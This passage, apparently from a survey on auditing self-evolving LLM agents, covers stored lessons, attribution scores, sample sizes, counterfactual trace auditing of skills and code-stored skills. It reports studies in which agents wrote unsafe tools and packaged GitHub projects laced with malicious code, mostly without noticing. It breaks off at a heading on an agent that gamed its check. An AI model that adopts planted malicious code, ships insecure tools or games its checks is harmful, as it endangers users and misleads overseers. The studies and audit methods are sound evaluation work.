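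In another task, the agent with lessons searched for Anker chargers, saw unrelated products, and followed a stored lesson on handling incomplete search results. It told the user the results contained no Anker chargers. The agent without lessons pressed Enter after typing the query and found several.

These cases are evidence against the idea that agents ignore their lessons. A success rate can stay the same even when lessons change what an agent does. If lessons made an agent succeed at 15 of the 187 shopping tasks it would otherwise fail, and fail at 15 it would otherwise complete, replacing the lessons with symbols would change 30 outcomes but leave the success rate the same. Stored experience can also affect behaviour that a success rate doesn't measure. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found that experience from harmless tasks can make agents less safe in high-risk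 situations. Most of the plots in the faithful-use study show success rates, so they are much better evidence about whether lessons help than about whether agents use them.

### Tasks that need no stored material

If a model already knows how to answer a question, neither lessons nor episodes help much. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ExpeL on 100 questions from each of two more benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

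| Alteration | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Episodes empty | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Episodes shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Episodes irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons empty | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons corrupt | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

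None of the alterations moved the score by more than seven points, which fits the explanation. All seven alterations lowered the larger model's score on MuSiQue, and six raised the smaller model's. These patterns could easily be chance, because every comparison in a column uses the same unaltered run. If that run happened to go well, every alteration would look slightly harmful.

### Measuring influence with gradients

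For their second explanation, that models favour nearby text, Zhao and colleagues looked inside the Qwen3 models. They used a method related to integrated gradients, a standard way to divide responsibility for an output among the parts of the input. The standard version starts from a neutral input x′, such as a blank, and moves in small steps to the real input x. At each step it measures how much a tiny change in feature i would change the output F, and it adds up the results:

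IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here α runs from 0 at the neutral input to 1 at the real one.

Zhao and colleagues give a different formula, which applies to attention. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which control how much each token draws on the others. For head h in layer l, the score is

IG_{h,l} = A_{h,l}ᵀ ⊙ |∂L(Y | X) / ∂A_{h,l}|

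A is the table of attention weights, and the raised T means that its rows and columns swap places. L is the model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the output Y after the input X. The symbol ⊙ means that corresponding entries are multiplied. An input token therefore scores highly for an output token if the output token draws on it heavily and the loss is sensitive to that connection. The score for a section of the prompt is the sum over output tokens, averaged over the section's tokens:

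IG(section) = (1/|T|) Σ_{i∈T} Σ_{j∈Y} IG_{h,l}[i, j]

where T is the set of tokens in the section. Unlike the standard method, this one has no path from a neutral input and no integral.

Even this took too much computation for long prompts, so the researchers instead computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each token's embedding and averaged the lengths of these gradients. They cite earlier work in which this simpler measure correlated strongly with the attention-based score.

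They divided ExpeL's prompt into the system instruction, lessons, episodes and the record of the current attempt. On household tasks with Qwen3-32B, lessons had low scores in every layer, whether they were intact, damaged or irrelevant. Episodes had moderate scores, and the current attempt dominated the later layers. The smaller Qwen3 models gave similar results.

This is consistent with the idea that models neglect lessons, but there are several other ways to get a low score. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be close to zero even when removing the whole lesson would change everything. Suppose the probability that the coding agent installs version 1 is

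p = 1 / (1 + e^−(8s − 2))

where s is the strength of the note in the model's input, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Without the note p is 12%, and with it 99.8%, so the note nearly always decides what the agent does. But with the loss −ln p, the size of the gradient at s = 1 is only 0.02, because the model is already almost certain. Standard integrated gradients, applied to ln p, would add up the changes all the way from s = 0 and give the note a score of 2.12.

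Averaging over tokens can also hide a decisive detail. If "version 1" matters and the other 200 tokens in the lessons don't, the average will be low. The scores also favour the current attempt because the researchers computed them just before the agent's final action, when the record already included the results of its earlier decisions. If a lesson had led the agent to the right room ten steps before, the scores could attribute much of the lesson's effect to the record of the agent being there.

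Another reason for caution is that when the researchers blanked out the lessons (the "empty" intervention), the score for that section rose in the early and middle layers. They suggest that the model at first treats the slot as potentially informative. Whatever the cause, the higher score can't mean that the model is making more use of the section's content, because the section was blank.

One possible remedy for the low scores of lessons is to supply a lesson when the agent is making a decision instead of at the top of the prompt. The same group tried this in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026). Their method, ExpWeaver, lets an agent call on stored experience only when it needs it, while reasoning before an action. They report that how an agent uses experience matters as well as how it stores it. An auditor could use the agent's requests for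 lessons to choose where to intervene, although an agent can request a lesson and then disregard it.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A change in success rate may be too small for an experiment to detect. Two conventions govern how many runs are enough. The significance level is the risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size, and 80% is a common target. For independent runs, the number needed in each condition is about

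n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the success rate and d is the change to detect. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. With a success rate of 50%, detecting a change of 10 percentage points takes

n = 7.84 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 392

runs with the original lesson and 392 with the altered one. Halving the change to 5 points quadruples the number, to 1,568 in each condition.

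Most of the benchmarks in the faithful-use study are much smaller. The table shows the smallest change each would detect with 80% power, assuming the agent attempts each task once per condition and succeeds half the time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest detectable change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, FEVER or WebShop | 100 | 20 |
| WebArena, forum | 106 | 19 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 134 | 17 |
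| WebArena, shopping | 187 | 14 |
| WebArena, all four sites together | 584 | 8 |

In the G-Memory results above, replacing the collected episodes reduced the number of completed tasks by 41, far more than chance would explain. Replacing the lessons with symbols reduced it by one. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for that one-task difference runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 9, so the lessons could still have had a moderate effect. Emptying the agents' own episodes reduced the number by nine, which isn't statistically significant by itself.

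Because the agents attempted the same tasks in both conditions, a paired test, which compares the two outcomes for each task, can be more sensitive. Suppose an altered lesson turns 15% of tasks from success to failure and 5% from failure to success. The net change is again 10 points, but a paired test needs only about 154 tasks to detect it, because it disregards the 80% of tasks whose outcome stays the same. Most of this advantage disappears if outcomes vary a lot from run to run.

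Small samples don't fully explain the finding, because the same benchmarks were large enough to reveal the effect of altering episodes, and the small effect of altering lessons recurred across several systems and models. These lessons seem to have usually affected success much less than the episodes did. Showing that a lesson's content has no effect would require narrow confidence intervals around zero. With 1,568 runs in each condition, a success rate near 50% and no observed difference, the interval would extend about 3.5 percentage points either side of zero.

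### Scores that move when nothing has changed

The formula for sample size assumes that chance variation follows a simple model. It is safer to measure this variation by running the unaltered agent repeatedly and comparing the results. This measured null shows how large a difference between the altered and unaltered agents must be to suggest a real effect.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers and put an untrained copy through the same evaluation. They studied training that changes the model's weights, but an auditor who alters a stored lesson faces the same measurement problem.

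The untrained copy answered the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely next token and should in theory produce the same answer each time. Fifteen verdicts still changed. Nine right answers became wrong and six wrong answers became right, so a model that had learned nothing appeared to have got worse. The overall score fell by only 1.5 points because most of the changes cancelled out.

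The main cause was batching, in which a server processes many requests together. In a separate test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed when the researchers sent 64 requests at once, compared with four when they sent one at a time. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet also ran at temperature zero in the faithful-use study. An agent may be less stable than a model answering a single question, because a slightly different first action can change everything it sees afterwards.

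The table of WebArena failures lists tasks that an agent completed without lessons and failed with them. Some of those agents might also have failed a second attempt without lessons, and repeating the runs without lessons would show roughly how many.

A single measurement of the null isn't reliable either. Xu and colleagues took 25 competition problems that the untrained model had failed 128 times in a row and gave the same model another 128 tries at each. It solved seven of them, each exactly once. Counting a problem as newly solved only after two successes eliminated these seven false discoveries. But when the researchers compared 11 evaluations of the untrained model with one another, the stricter rule still produced false discoveries for 5.8% of such problems on average, and 13.6% in the worst comparison. Four evaluations were too few for a stable estimate, and it took nine to get consistently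 within two points of the 11-run figure.

Xu and colleagues addressed this by pooling all 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and testing each problem against it. When they held out each evaluation in turn and tested it as if it came from a trained model, they found no false discoveries.

They also warn about small tests. A check with ten prompts suggested that training had made the model 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. In three later repeats, the measured drops were 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, but neither of the other repeats confirmed it. The researchers therefore reported only that any effect was smaller than about 11 points, not that training had no effect.

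For the coding agent, the auditor can repeat the chart task with the original note to see how often the agent installs each version. Mixing these runs with the altered ones, instead of doing all of one kind first, keeps the auditor from mistaking a change on the model provider's servers for an effect of the note.

Recording the version in the installation command can also require far fewer runs than checking whether the chart renders. If the agent installs version 1 in nine of ten runs with the original note and in one of ten when the note recommends version 2, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. Twenty runs are then enough, whereas detecting a small change in the success rate could take thousands. But the auditor must choose this measure before looking at the results, because a long transcript contains many details that could differ by chance.

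Testing every lesson in a store raises the risk of false alarms. An auditor who tests 200 lessons at the 5% level should expect about ten significant results even if none of the lessons has an effect. Xu and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. An auditor can do the same, then retest the flagged lessons with new runs. Lessons that seem to have no effect may also need retesting in groups, in case several give the same advice.

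## Comparing runs with and without a skill document

An auditor can measure the effect of a note about one package by checking which version the agent installs. The effect of a skill document is harder to measure because the document can contain a whole procedure, with examples and templates. It may change how an agent searches, which files it writes and when it stops, and an auditor can't choose measures for all of these effects in advance. The auditor can instead run the agent on the same task with and without the skill and compare the two logs step by step.

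### Counterfactual Trace Auditing

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, automated this comparison. Suppose the coding agent draws the same chart twice, once with its "installing packages" skill and once without. The program then works through six steps:

1. It turns each log into a list of events. An event is a read, a write, a search, a command or a passage of reasoning.
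2. It splits each run into phases using fixed rules. Orientation is everything before the first write, implementation is writing, validation is running tests or builds, debugging is editing after a failed test, and finalisation is whatever follows success.
3. It aligns the phases of the two runs by dynamic time warping, a method that can match one phase in one run to several in the other. A match costs 0 if the phases are of the same type and 1 if they aren't, and the program looks for the lowest total. If only the run with the skill fails a test, fixes the code and tests again, the extra debugging phase adds 1.
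4. Within matched phases, it aligns intentions. An intention is a passage of reasoning together with the actions that follow it. The program compares the words of two passages, gives rare words more weight, and matches the passages if their cosine similarity reaches 0.5.
5. It records a divergence when matched intentions lead to different files, different content, different outcomes, or an action in only one run. A separate pass looks for files that only the agent with the skill wrote to.
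6. Five rule-based detectors score each divergence from 0 to 1, and a label applies from 0.5 upwards. One divergence can get several labels or none.

The table defines the labels, with invented examples for the coding agent. The counts, calculated from published averages, are from the experiment described below.

| Label | Type | What the detector looks for | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
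| Procedural scaffolding | Helpful | A step from the skill that the other run omits | The agent reads the lock file before installing | 11 |
| Edge-case prompting | Helpful | An extra check for a case that the skill lists | The agent's code handles a missing lock file | 186 |
| Redundant exploration | Neutral | Extra work that ends in much the same code | The agent rebuilds the environment three times | 42 |
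| Surface anchoring | Harmful | Text copied from the skill that doesn't suit the project | The agent copies "version 1" into a project that needs version 2 | 184 |
| Concept bleed | Harmful | Extra content that the task didn't ask for | The agent adds a document on package policy | 99 |

### Many labels, little change in score

Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each of 49 software tasks, once with a skill and once without. With the skill, the share of tests passed rose by an average of 0.3 percentage points, and it didn't change on 45 of the tasks. In the logs of these runs, the program found 696 divergences and assigned 522 labels.

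| Tests passed without the skill | Tasks | Change (points) | Token use with the skill, relative to without | Labels per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 37 | −0.5 | 1.64 | 11.2 |
| 50–90% | 10 | +3.6 | 2.77 | 9.2 |
| Under 50% | 2 | 0.0 | 2.60 | 7.5 |
| All | 49 | +0.3 | 1.91 | 10.7 |

The score could hardly show a benefit on the 37 easy tasks because it had almost no room to rise. Surface anchoring was the most common label on those tasks, at 4.4 per task, and edge-case prompting was the most common on the others. About 84% of divergences occurred in the orientation and implementation phases.

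The token figures depend heavily on one task, configuring GitLab's automated builds, which used 22.24 times as many tokens with the skill. Excluding that task lowers the average ratio from 1.91 to 1.49 overall and from 2.77 to 0.61 for the ten middle tasks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that gains on the middle tasks often come with much higher token use, but most of those tasks seem to have used fewer tokens with the skill. Two tasks have ratios of 0.01 and 0.02, which may well be counting errors.

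The evidence of waste on easy tasks is broader. On 12 of the 37 tasks, the agent used at least 1.5 times as many tokens with the skill and gained nothing. In a financial modelling task, it finished the same work and then kept checking it, using 6.8 times as many tokens as it did without the skill.

### The failure that got no label

Only one task got worse with the skill, and none of its nine divergences received a label. The agent had to write a set of prompts and a script to evaluate them. It passed every test without the skill and 80% of them with it. Zhou and colleagues explain that the skill ends with a step to commit and document the work, and that the agent took this step as the end of the task and skipped its usual checks. They tentatively call this "premature closure", but didn't add a sixth label based on one case.

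The printed log only partly supports this. The agent with the skill ran its tests and tried its script several times, but the agent without the skill kept checking for longer. The two agents also ran their scripts with different options, so the scripts may have had different interfaces. A mismatch between the interface and the hidden tests could explain the lower score equally well.

If the explanation is right, the labels have a gap, because none of them covers a useful step that the skill makes the agent leave out. Four of them apply when the run with the skill contains something extra, and procedural scaffolding applies when the run without the skill is missing a step.

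The labels can also make a skill's effect look worse than it was. In a task on defensive shell scripting, the agent copied the skill's template almost word for word and wrote an unrequested document called DEFENSIVE_PATTERNS.md. Thirteen of the task's 16 labels were harmful, yet the task had the largest gain of all 49, at 18.2 points. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the copied text was correct, so the detector for surface anchoring probably flags harmless copying as well, even though it is supposed to require that the text be incompatible with the project.

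### Two runs without the skill

A comparison of logs needs a measured null too. To get one, an auditor can put two runs *without* the skill through the same program, treating one as if it had the skill. If D counts the divergences between two runs, a simple estimate of the skill's contribution is

E = mean D(with, without) − mean D(without, without)

with each mean taken over several pairs of runs. Zhou and colleagues found 14.2 divergences per task. If two runs without the skill typically differed in 12 places, only about two of the 14 would be left for the skill to explain. The same check works for labels. A three-word phrase from the skill document can easily appear in one agent's code and not the other's when neither agent has seen the document.

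The full paper doesn't include this comparison. Zhou and colleagues had planned three runs per condition on 17 tasks, but covered all 49 tasks once instead. They state that they can't estimate the variation within a task and that their comparison is descriptive, not causal. The 522 labels therefore describe differences between pairs of runs, without showing how many the skills caused.

Other studies suggest that chance could account for a good share of these differences. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions on identical inputs, and it was the most consistent of the four models tested. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes three runs of one agent with one skill. The agent read the skill document every time but used one of its scripts in only one run, and all three runs passed the tests. Chance differences matter most when a program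 acts on them. *SelfEvoSkill* (2026) compares one run with a skill and one without it to decide how to revise the skill, so a chance difference could become a permanent edit.

Zhou and colleagues also haven't validated the labels or the rules for phases. They developed the categories after reading about 50 divergences, and they have no human labels to compare with the program's. On 16 of the 49 tasks, the phase rules found no phases, and the program treated the whole log as implementation.

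A different labelling scheme can give very different results. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, also compared matched runs and labelled 65.7% of skill cases "procedural anchoring", in which a skill steers the agent towards reliable steps. The closest label in Zhou and colleagues' scheme, procedural scaffolding, makes up 2% of their total. The two studies differ in their tasks and definitions, and neither percentage means much without its definition.

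### Stronger evidence that conduct changes

Studies with repeated runs better support the general claim that a skill can change an agent's behaviour without changing its score. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) compares nine learned skills with the skills they started from, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For seven of the nine, the change in success was smaller than the spread between runs of the starting skill. But with eight of the nine, the agent read more input in every run than in any run with the starting skill. With GPT-6-Luna, this was true of only three.

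*Residual Skill Optimization for Text-to-SQL Ensembles* (2026) measures the similarity of two runs by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Repeated runs mostly scored between 0.75 and 0.85, where 1 means identical. Scores for runs with different skills varied much more, and some were much lower, so those skills changed the agent's approach more than random variation did.

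*SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) held a skill's content fixed and changed only its layout. One version put everything in a single file, and the other split it into a short main file that pointed to supporting files. Over five runs on each of 82 tasks, the agent used an average of 3.85 separate skill resources per run with the split version, compared with 1.18 with the single file, and passed 17 more of the 410 runs. Some of the increase in resources used is automatic, because the split version has more files to open.

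### SWE-Skills-Bench

The 49 tasks came from an early version of *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that now has 98 public skills with ten tasks each. *SWE-Skills-Bench* ran every task with and without its skill in four combinations of model and harness, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% without the skill to 76.9% with it.

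For each skill, a test checked whether the ten differences leaned in one direction. If the skill had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs would be equally likely. The p-value is the share of those patterns whose average difference is at least as far from zero as the observed average. By this test, four skills helped, two did harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. The six detected effects are only slightly more than the five or so false alarms that 98 tests at the 5% level could produce.

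Two of the six are still convincing. A skill for asynchronous Python lowered scores by 16 to 19 points in all four combinations. A skill for Viper, a configuration library, raised them by 17.7 points on average by getting more runs to use the library. In the logs, all 40 runs with the skill used Viper, compared with 20 of the 40 without the skill. Counting one specific action over many runs gives a much clearer result here than labelling every difference in a single pair of runs.

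The enlarged benchmark also covers the four skills whose scores changed in Zhou and colleagues' experiment:

| Skill | Zhou and colleagues, one pair (points) | Han and colleagues, 40 pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | −20.0 | +2.9 |
| Defensive shell scripting | +18.2 | −1.4 |
| GitLab builds | +14.3 | +0.8 |
| Adding an admin API endpoint | +4.0 | +0.6 |

This is what one would expect if the single-run changes were mostly chance, though it isn't a replication because the models and tasks differ. The 18.2-point gain corresponds to just two more tests out of 11.

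Han and colleagues also ran each condition once per task, and chance may explain more of their results than they acknowledge. Scores differed by at least 50 points in 240 pairs, with 118 losses and 122 gains, which is close to the even split chance would produce. They conclude that a skill's value depends on the model and harness, partly because 40 of the 98 skills switched between helpful and harmful when the same model ran in a different harness. But if the skills had no effect, nearly half would still switch by chance.

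In their best example of harm, a task asked for four workflow files in a folder called "ci". The skill contained a template for that kind of workflow, but the template's first line gave a different folder. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed every check without the skill. With the skill, it put the files in the template's folder and passed 12.5% of the checks. The same thing happened on two other tasks for that skill.

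In *SkillsBench*, curated skills raised pass rates by 16.6 points, which seems to contradict these results. Much of the gap probably comes from how tasks were selected for the two benchmarks. Reviewers for *SkillsBench* rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Without skills, its agents also passed only 33.9% of tasks, which left more room to improve. *SkillsBench* measures how much good skills help on tasks where help is needed, whereas *SWE-Skills-Bench* is closer to what a developer can expect from installing a public skill for routine programming.

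### Skills that agents write for themselves

*SkillsBench* also tested skills that agents wrote for themselves. One session read the task and wrote a skill without solving the task, and a new session then attempted the task with that skill. These are the percentages of tasks passed:

| Model and harness | No skill | Self-written skill | Curated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
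| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Judging by the logs, the results seem to have causes other than badly written skills. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skill, so its content can't have caused the result. Claude Code wrote the skill and attempted the task in two sessions of the same run, and writing the skill sometimes used up the effort needed for the task. In one case, the first session produced a correct 3D file but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

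When agents did use their own skills, the content could greatly affect the results. One skill listed it as a "critical gotcha" that a 3D scan was in millimetres, and in two runs the agent followed this and calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Ten days later, the benchmark's developers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too. The clearest success came from a skill that was effectively an answer key, since it listed the faulty components and the exact identifiers that the tests would check.

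Skills written from experience can do better. Jiang and colleagues had a model write skills from five earlier attempts. On a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time without a skill, 75.5% with skills based on five successes, and 51.6% with skills based on five failures. The attempts appear to come from the same tasks as the test, so some of the gain may come from remembered solutions. An auditor still has reason to check which attempts a skill came from and whether they succeeded.

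### Auditing a collection of skills

Han and colleagues explicitly loaded the right skill at the start of each run. In normal use, an agent has to choose from the installed skills. Jiang and colleagues found that as the number of available skills grew from 5 to 100, the intended skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those an agent used. Success stayed about the same because related skills often helped too.

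Kang (2026), in *SkillSeam*, tested the effects of poor organisation in a skill collection. Kang started with 16 well-organised skills and added one defect at a time, keeping the earlier ones, and ran 32 tasks at each stage. Duplicate skills and overlapping responsibilities had no effect on accuracy in this sequence, so Kang tested them separately with two skills at a time.

| Defect | Measure | Before | After |
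|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely needed detail in the main skill files | Skill text loaded per task (tokens) | 357 | 570 |
| A reference that leads nowhere | Total tokens per task | 13,052 | 21,400 |
| A second skill for the same job under another name | Tasks in which the agent chose the duplicate | 0 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Two skills that claim the same two jobs | Checks in which the agent reported a conflict | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
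| Vague descriptions of when to use each skill | Tasks with conflicting choices | 3 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| One small skill merged and one large skill split | Accuracy | 90.6% | 78.1% |

Vague descriptions produced the strongest result. Twenty-seven tasks changed from no conflict to conflict, and none changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, the probability of a split this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)²⁷, or about 1 in 67 million. Accuracy fell by only one task in 32, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

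For the duplicate skill, Kang wrote 16 pairs of requests with the same meaning, such as recording an expense and logging a purchase. In eight pairs, the wording determined which skill the agent chose. This is harmless while the two skills agree, but if somebody updates only one, some users will get the old procedure because of how they phrased their request.

The figure for overlapping jobs needs more caution. Kang asked the agent directly whether two skills claimed the same job, and they did. When the agent carried out tasks instead, it used the wrong skill in 3 of 32, which could be chance. Earlier versions of both two-skill tests found nothing, and Kang redesigned them to be more sensitive. The drop in accuracy in the last row is four tasks and isn't statistically significant. All the results come from one suite of tasks and a single random seed, and the main sequence used one model.

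Misplaced instructions are a related problem. Suppose the "installing packages" skill applies to only one project, but this condition is in the main text instead of the short description. The agent then reads it only after choosing the skill. The opposite mistake is to put a long troubleshooting guide in the main file, where the agent reads it on every installation. The first row of Kang's table measures this extra reading.

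Reading a collection of skills can produce a long list of suspected conflicts, many of which may not matter. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) reports 1,182 confirmed inconsistencies in 575 skills and, as its title indicates, distinguishes these from problems that occur when an agent runs. To test each suspected conflict, the auditor can write the same request in several ways and run each version a few times with both skills installed and with each one alone. The auditor then records which skill the agent loads and what the agent does. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) makes a similar comparison by pairing an installed skill with a harmless one that does the same job. It measures which functions of the installed skill are lost and whether the agent tells the user.

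## Reviewing and testing skills stored as code

Many skill folders contain scripts as well as instructions. A model interprets the instructions anew on every run, but a script will normally do the same thing every time if its inputs, files and software versions stay the same.

Storing skills as code lets an auditor use methods that don't work on prose. A test runs the script on chosen inputs and compares the result with the correct one. Static analysis examines the code without running it, for example by listing the commands it could issue or tracing where it sends a password it reads from a file. The operating system can also restrict a script to one folder, whatever the script contains. An auditor can compare two versions line by line, as with a prompt, but can also run the same tests on both to see what the change does.

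None of this determines when the model calls the script or with which arguments. The coding agent might skip its version check, or run it on another project's lock file. Scripts can also interfere with each other. If one script empties the lock file and another removes every package the lock file doesn't list, each may work as written, but together they will remove every package.

### Voyager's library

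Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, had an early library of skills stored as code. GPT-4 wrote each program from a prompt that included related programs from the library and instructions to make the code generic and reusable. A second GPT-4 instance judged whether the task was complete, and after four unsuccessful rounds the agent moved on to another task.

Once the judge accepted a program, GPT-3.5 wrote a description of it, and the harness stored the program, indexed by the embedding of that description. For a new task, GPT-3.5 wrote a general suggestion for solving it. The harness combined the suggestion with feedback from the game, used the result to search the library, and gave GPT-4 the five best matches.

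The harness therefore found programs by their descriptions, and the method that Wang and colleagues describe has no step that compares those descriptions with the code the game ran. The judge's check also covered only one task in one state of the game.

One of the programs printed in the paper makes a stone shovel. If the agent is short of sticks and has fewer than two acacia planks, the program sends it to mine an acacia log. "Makes a stone shovel" would be a natural description of this program, and an accurate one where GPT-4 wrote it. But sticks can be made from any wood, and an agent carrying plenty of oak planks would still go looking for acacia and could fail if there was none nearby.

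Code can also do more than its description says, and NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* gives this as one reason to check a skill before installing it. An auditor can look for both kinds of mismatch by writing a description from the code alone, including what the code needs and changes, before reading the stored description and comparing the two.

### A function that passes its test

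Suppose the coding agent writes a function to repair a project after a bad installation. The numerical package is called numlib here.

```python
def restore_numlib(installed, locked, run):
    """Return numlib to the version in the lock file."""
    for name, version in installed.items():
        if version != locked.get(name):
            run(["pip", "uninstall", "-y", name])
            if name in locked:
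                run(["pip", "install", f"{name}=={locked[name]}"])
```

The first two arguments list package names with their versions, and `run` executes a command. The agent also writes a test, which collects the commands in a list instead of executing them:

```python
def test_restore_numlib():
    commands = []
    restore_numlib({"numlib": "2.0"}, {"numlib": "1.0"}, commands.append)
    assert commands[-1] == ["pip", "install", "numlib==1.0"]
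```

The test passes, but the function acts on every installed package. It reinstalls any package whose version differs from the one in the lock file and removes any that the lock file doesn't list, such as a debugger that a developer installed by hand.

A careful reader could spot this, because the description mentions one package and the loop covers all of them, but the unit test can't detect it because its example contains only numlib.

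A property test would find this fault quickly. It generates many inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them. Here the rule is that every command must name numlib. The simplest counterexample is a project with one other package installed and an empty lock file, where the function issues a command to uninstall that package. Replacing the loop with a check of numlib alone fixes the fault.

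The function can also alter packages that other projects use, which neither test can detect. The `pip` command changes whichever Python installation is active, so this happens if the harness starts the function outside the project's own environment. To catch this, the auditor can start the function the way the harness does, but inside a container where only the project's folder is writable. An installation outside that folder then fails, and the log shows which folder the function tried to change.

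| Method | What it catches here | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A loop over all packages under a description that mentions one | Which Python installation the commands will change |
| Unit test | A crash, or the wrong version of numlib | Anything that happens to other packages |
| Property test | Commands that affect other packages | Rules that nobody thought to write, and effects of the real commands |
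| Restricted environment | An attempt to change a shared installation | Damage inside the permitted folder, and faults that this run doesn't trigger |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give a real example of the same fault in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system is a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own program. Version 6 gained a tool that replaces one piece of text with another everywhere it occurs in a file. The tests could not expose this because each piece of text occurs only once in the test file. The editing tool in version 24 makes no change if the text occurs more than once, and its tests include a file with the same line three times.

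### Tools that agents make and reuse

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how often agents write unsafe tools and reuse them. They built 25 cases, each aimed at a different type of security flaw. In each case the agent received two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless, such as extracting an archive into a folder, and the agent could save the code it wrote as a reusable tool. The second was riskier, such as extracting an archive that might contain a file whose path led outside the intended folder.

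Gemini 2.5 Pro read the record of the second task and judged whether the agent had acted safely. If it hadn't, the judge decided whether the tool itself was flawed or the agent had used a sound tool unsafely, for example by leaving out a check. These are the percentages of the 25 cases:

| Model | Unsafe | Flawed tool | Sound tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 48 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68 | 28 | 40 |
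| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 32 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68 | 48 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 28 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 | 32 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 24 | 32 |
| Average | 65.5 | 34.5 | 31.0 |

The rate of "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is for GPT-4o alone, the worst of the eight. In 62 of the 131 unsafe runs, the judge found nothing wrong with the tool, so a review of the tool's code would have missed nearly half of the problems.

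The researchers wrote five additional cases by hand, and one of them shows how this can happen. An agent made a tool to remove personal details from a customer database, using a fixed list of fields such as name and phone number. The tool did what it was written to do, but the agent then used it on medical records, which were the wrong kind of data for it. It left in patients' ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify someone.

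The percentages are rough, since each model had only 25 cases. The model used as judge also rated its own runs, which came out safest. The agents were told they would be rewarded for creating helpful tools, which may have encouraged them to save code they would otherwise have discarded. The rates also don't separate the effect of reuse from these models' general tendency to write insecure code. All eight models are now well out of date.

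### Adopting tools from outside

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would reject malicious code from the internet. They used a model to insert harmful code into eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples. They gave an agent each project as one long text and asked it to package the project as a tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the agent had noticed a security problem.

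Qwen3-235B refused the most samples, 7.28%, so the paper's figure of nearly 93% is the best model's failure rate. Qwen2.5-72B refused 4.85%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.70% and GPT-4o mini 2.16%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused 0.27%, or one of the 371 samples.

Much of this is due to the agent's instructions, which were to read mainly the project's README file and use the code only for reference. They didn't mention security. When the researchers asked agents to assess each project's safety and refuse unsafe ones, the refusal rate rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could recognise many of the problems but didn't look for them unless asked. Even when asked, they accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. The samples contained no clean projects, so the test didn't measure how often the agents would refuse harmless ones.

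When an agent writes its own tool, Shao and colleagues recommend static analysis before the agent saves it and another safety check, by a model, each time the agent reuses it in a new context. The second check is meant to catch unsafe uses of a sound tool, which a single review would miss. They didn't test this approach.

### An agent that gamed its check

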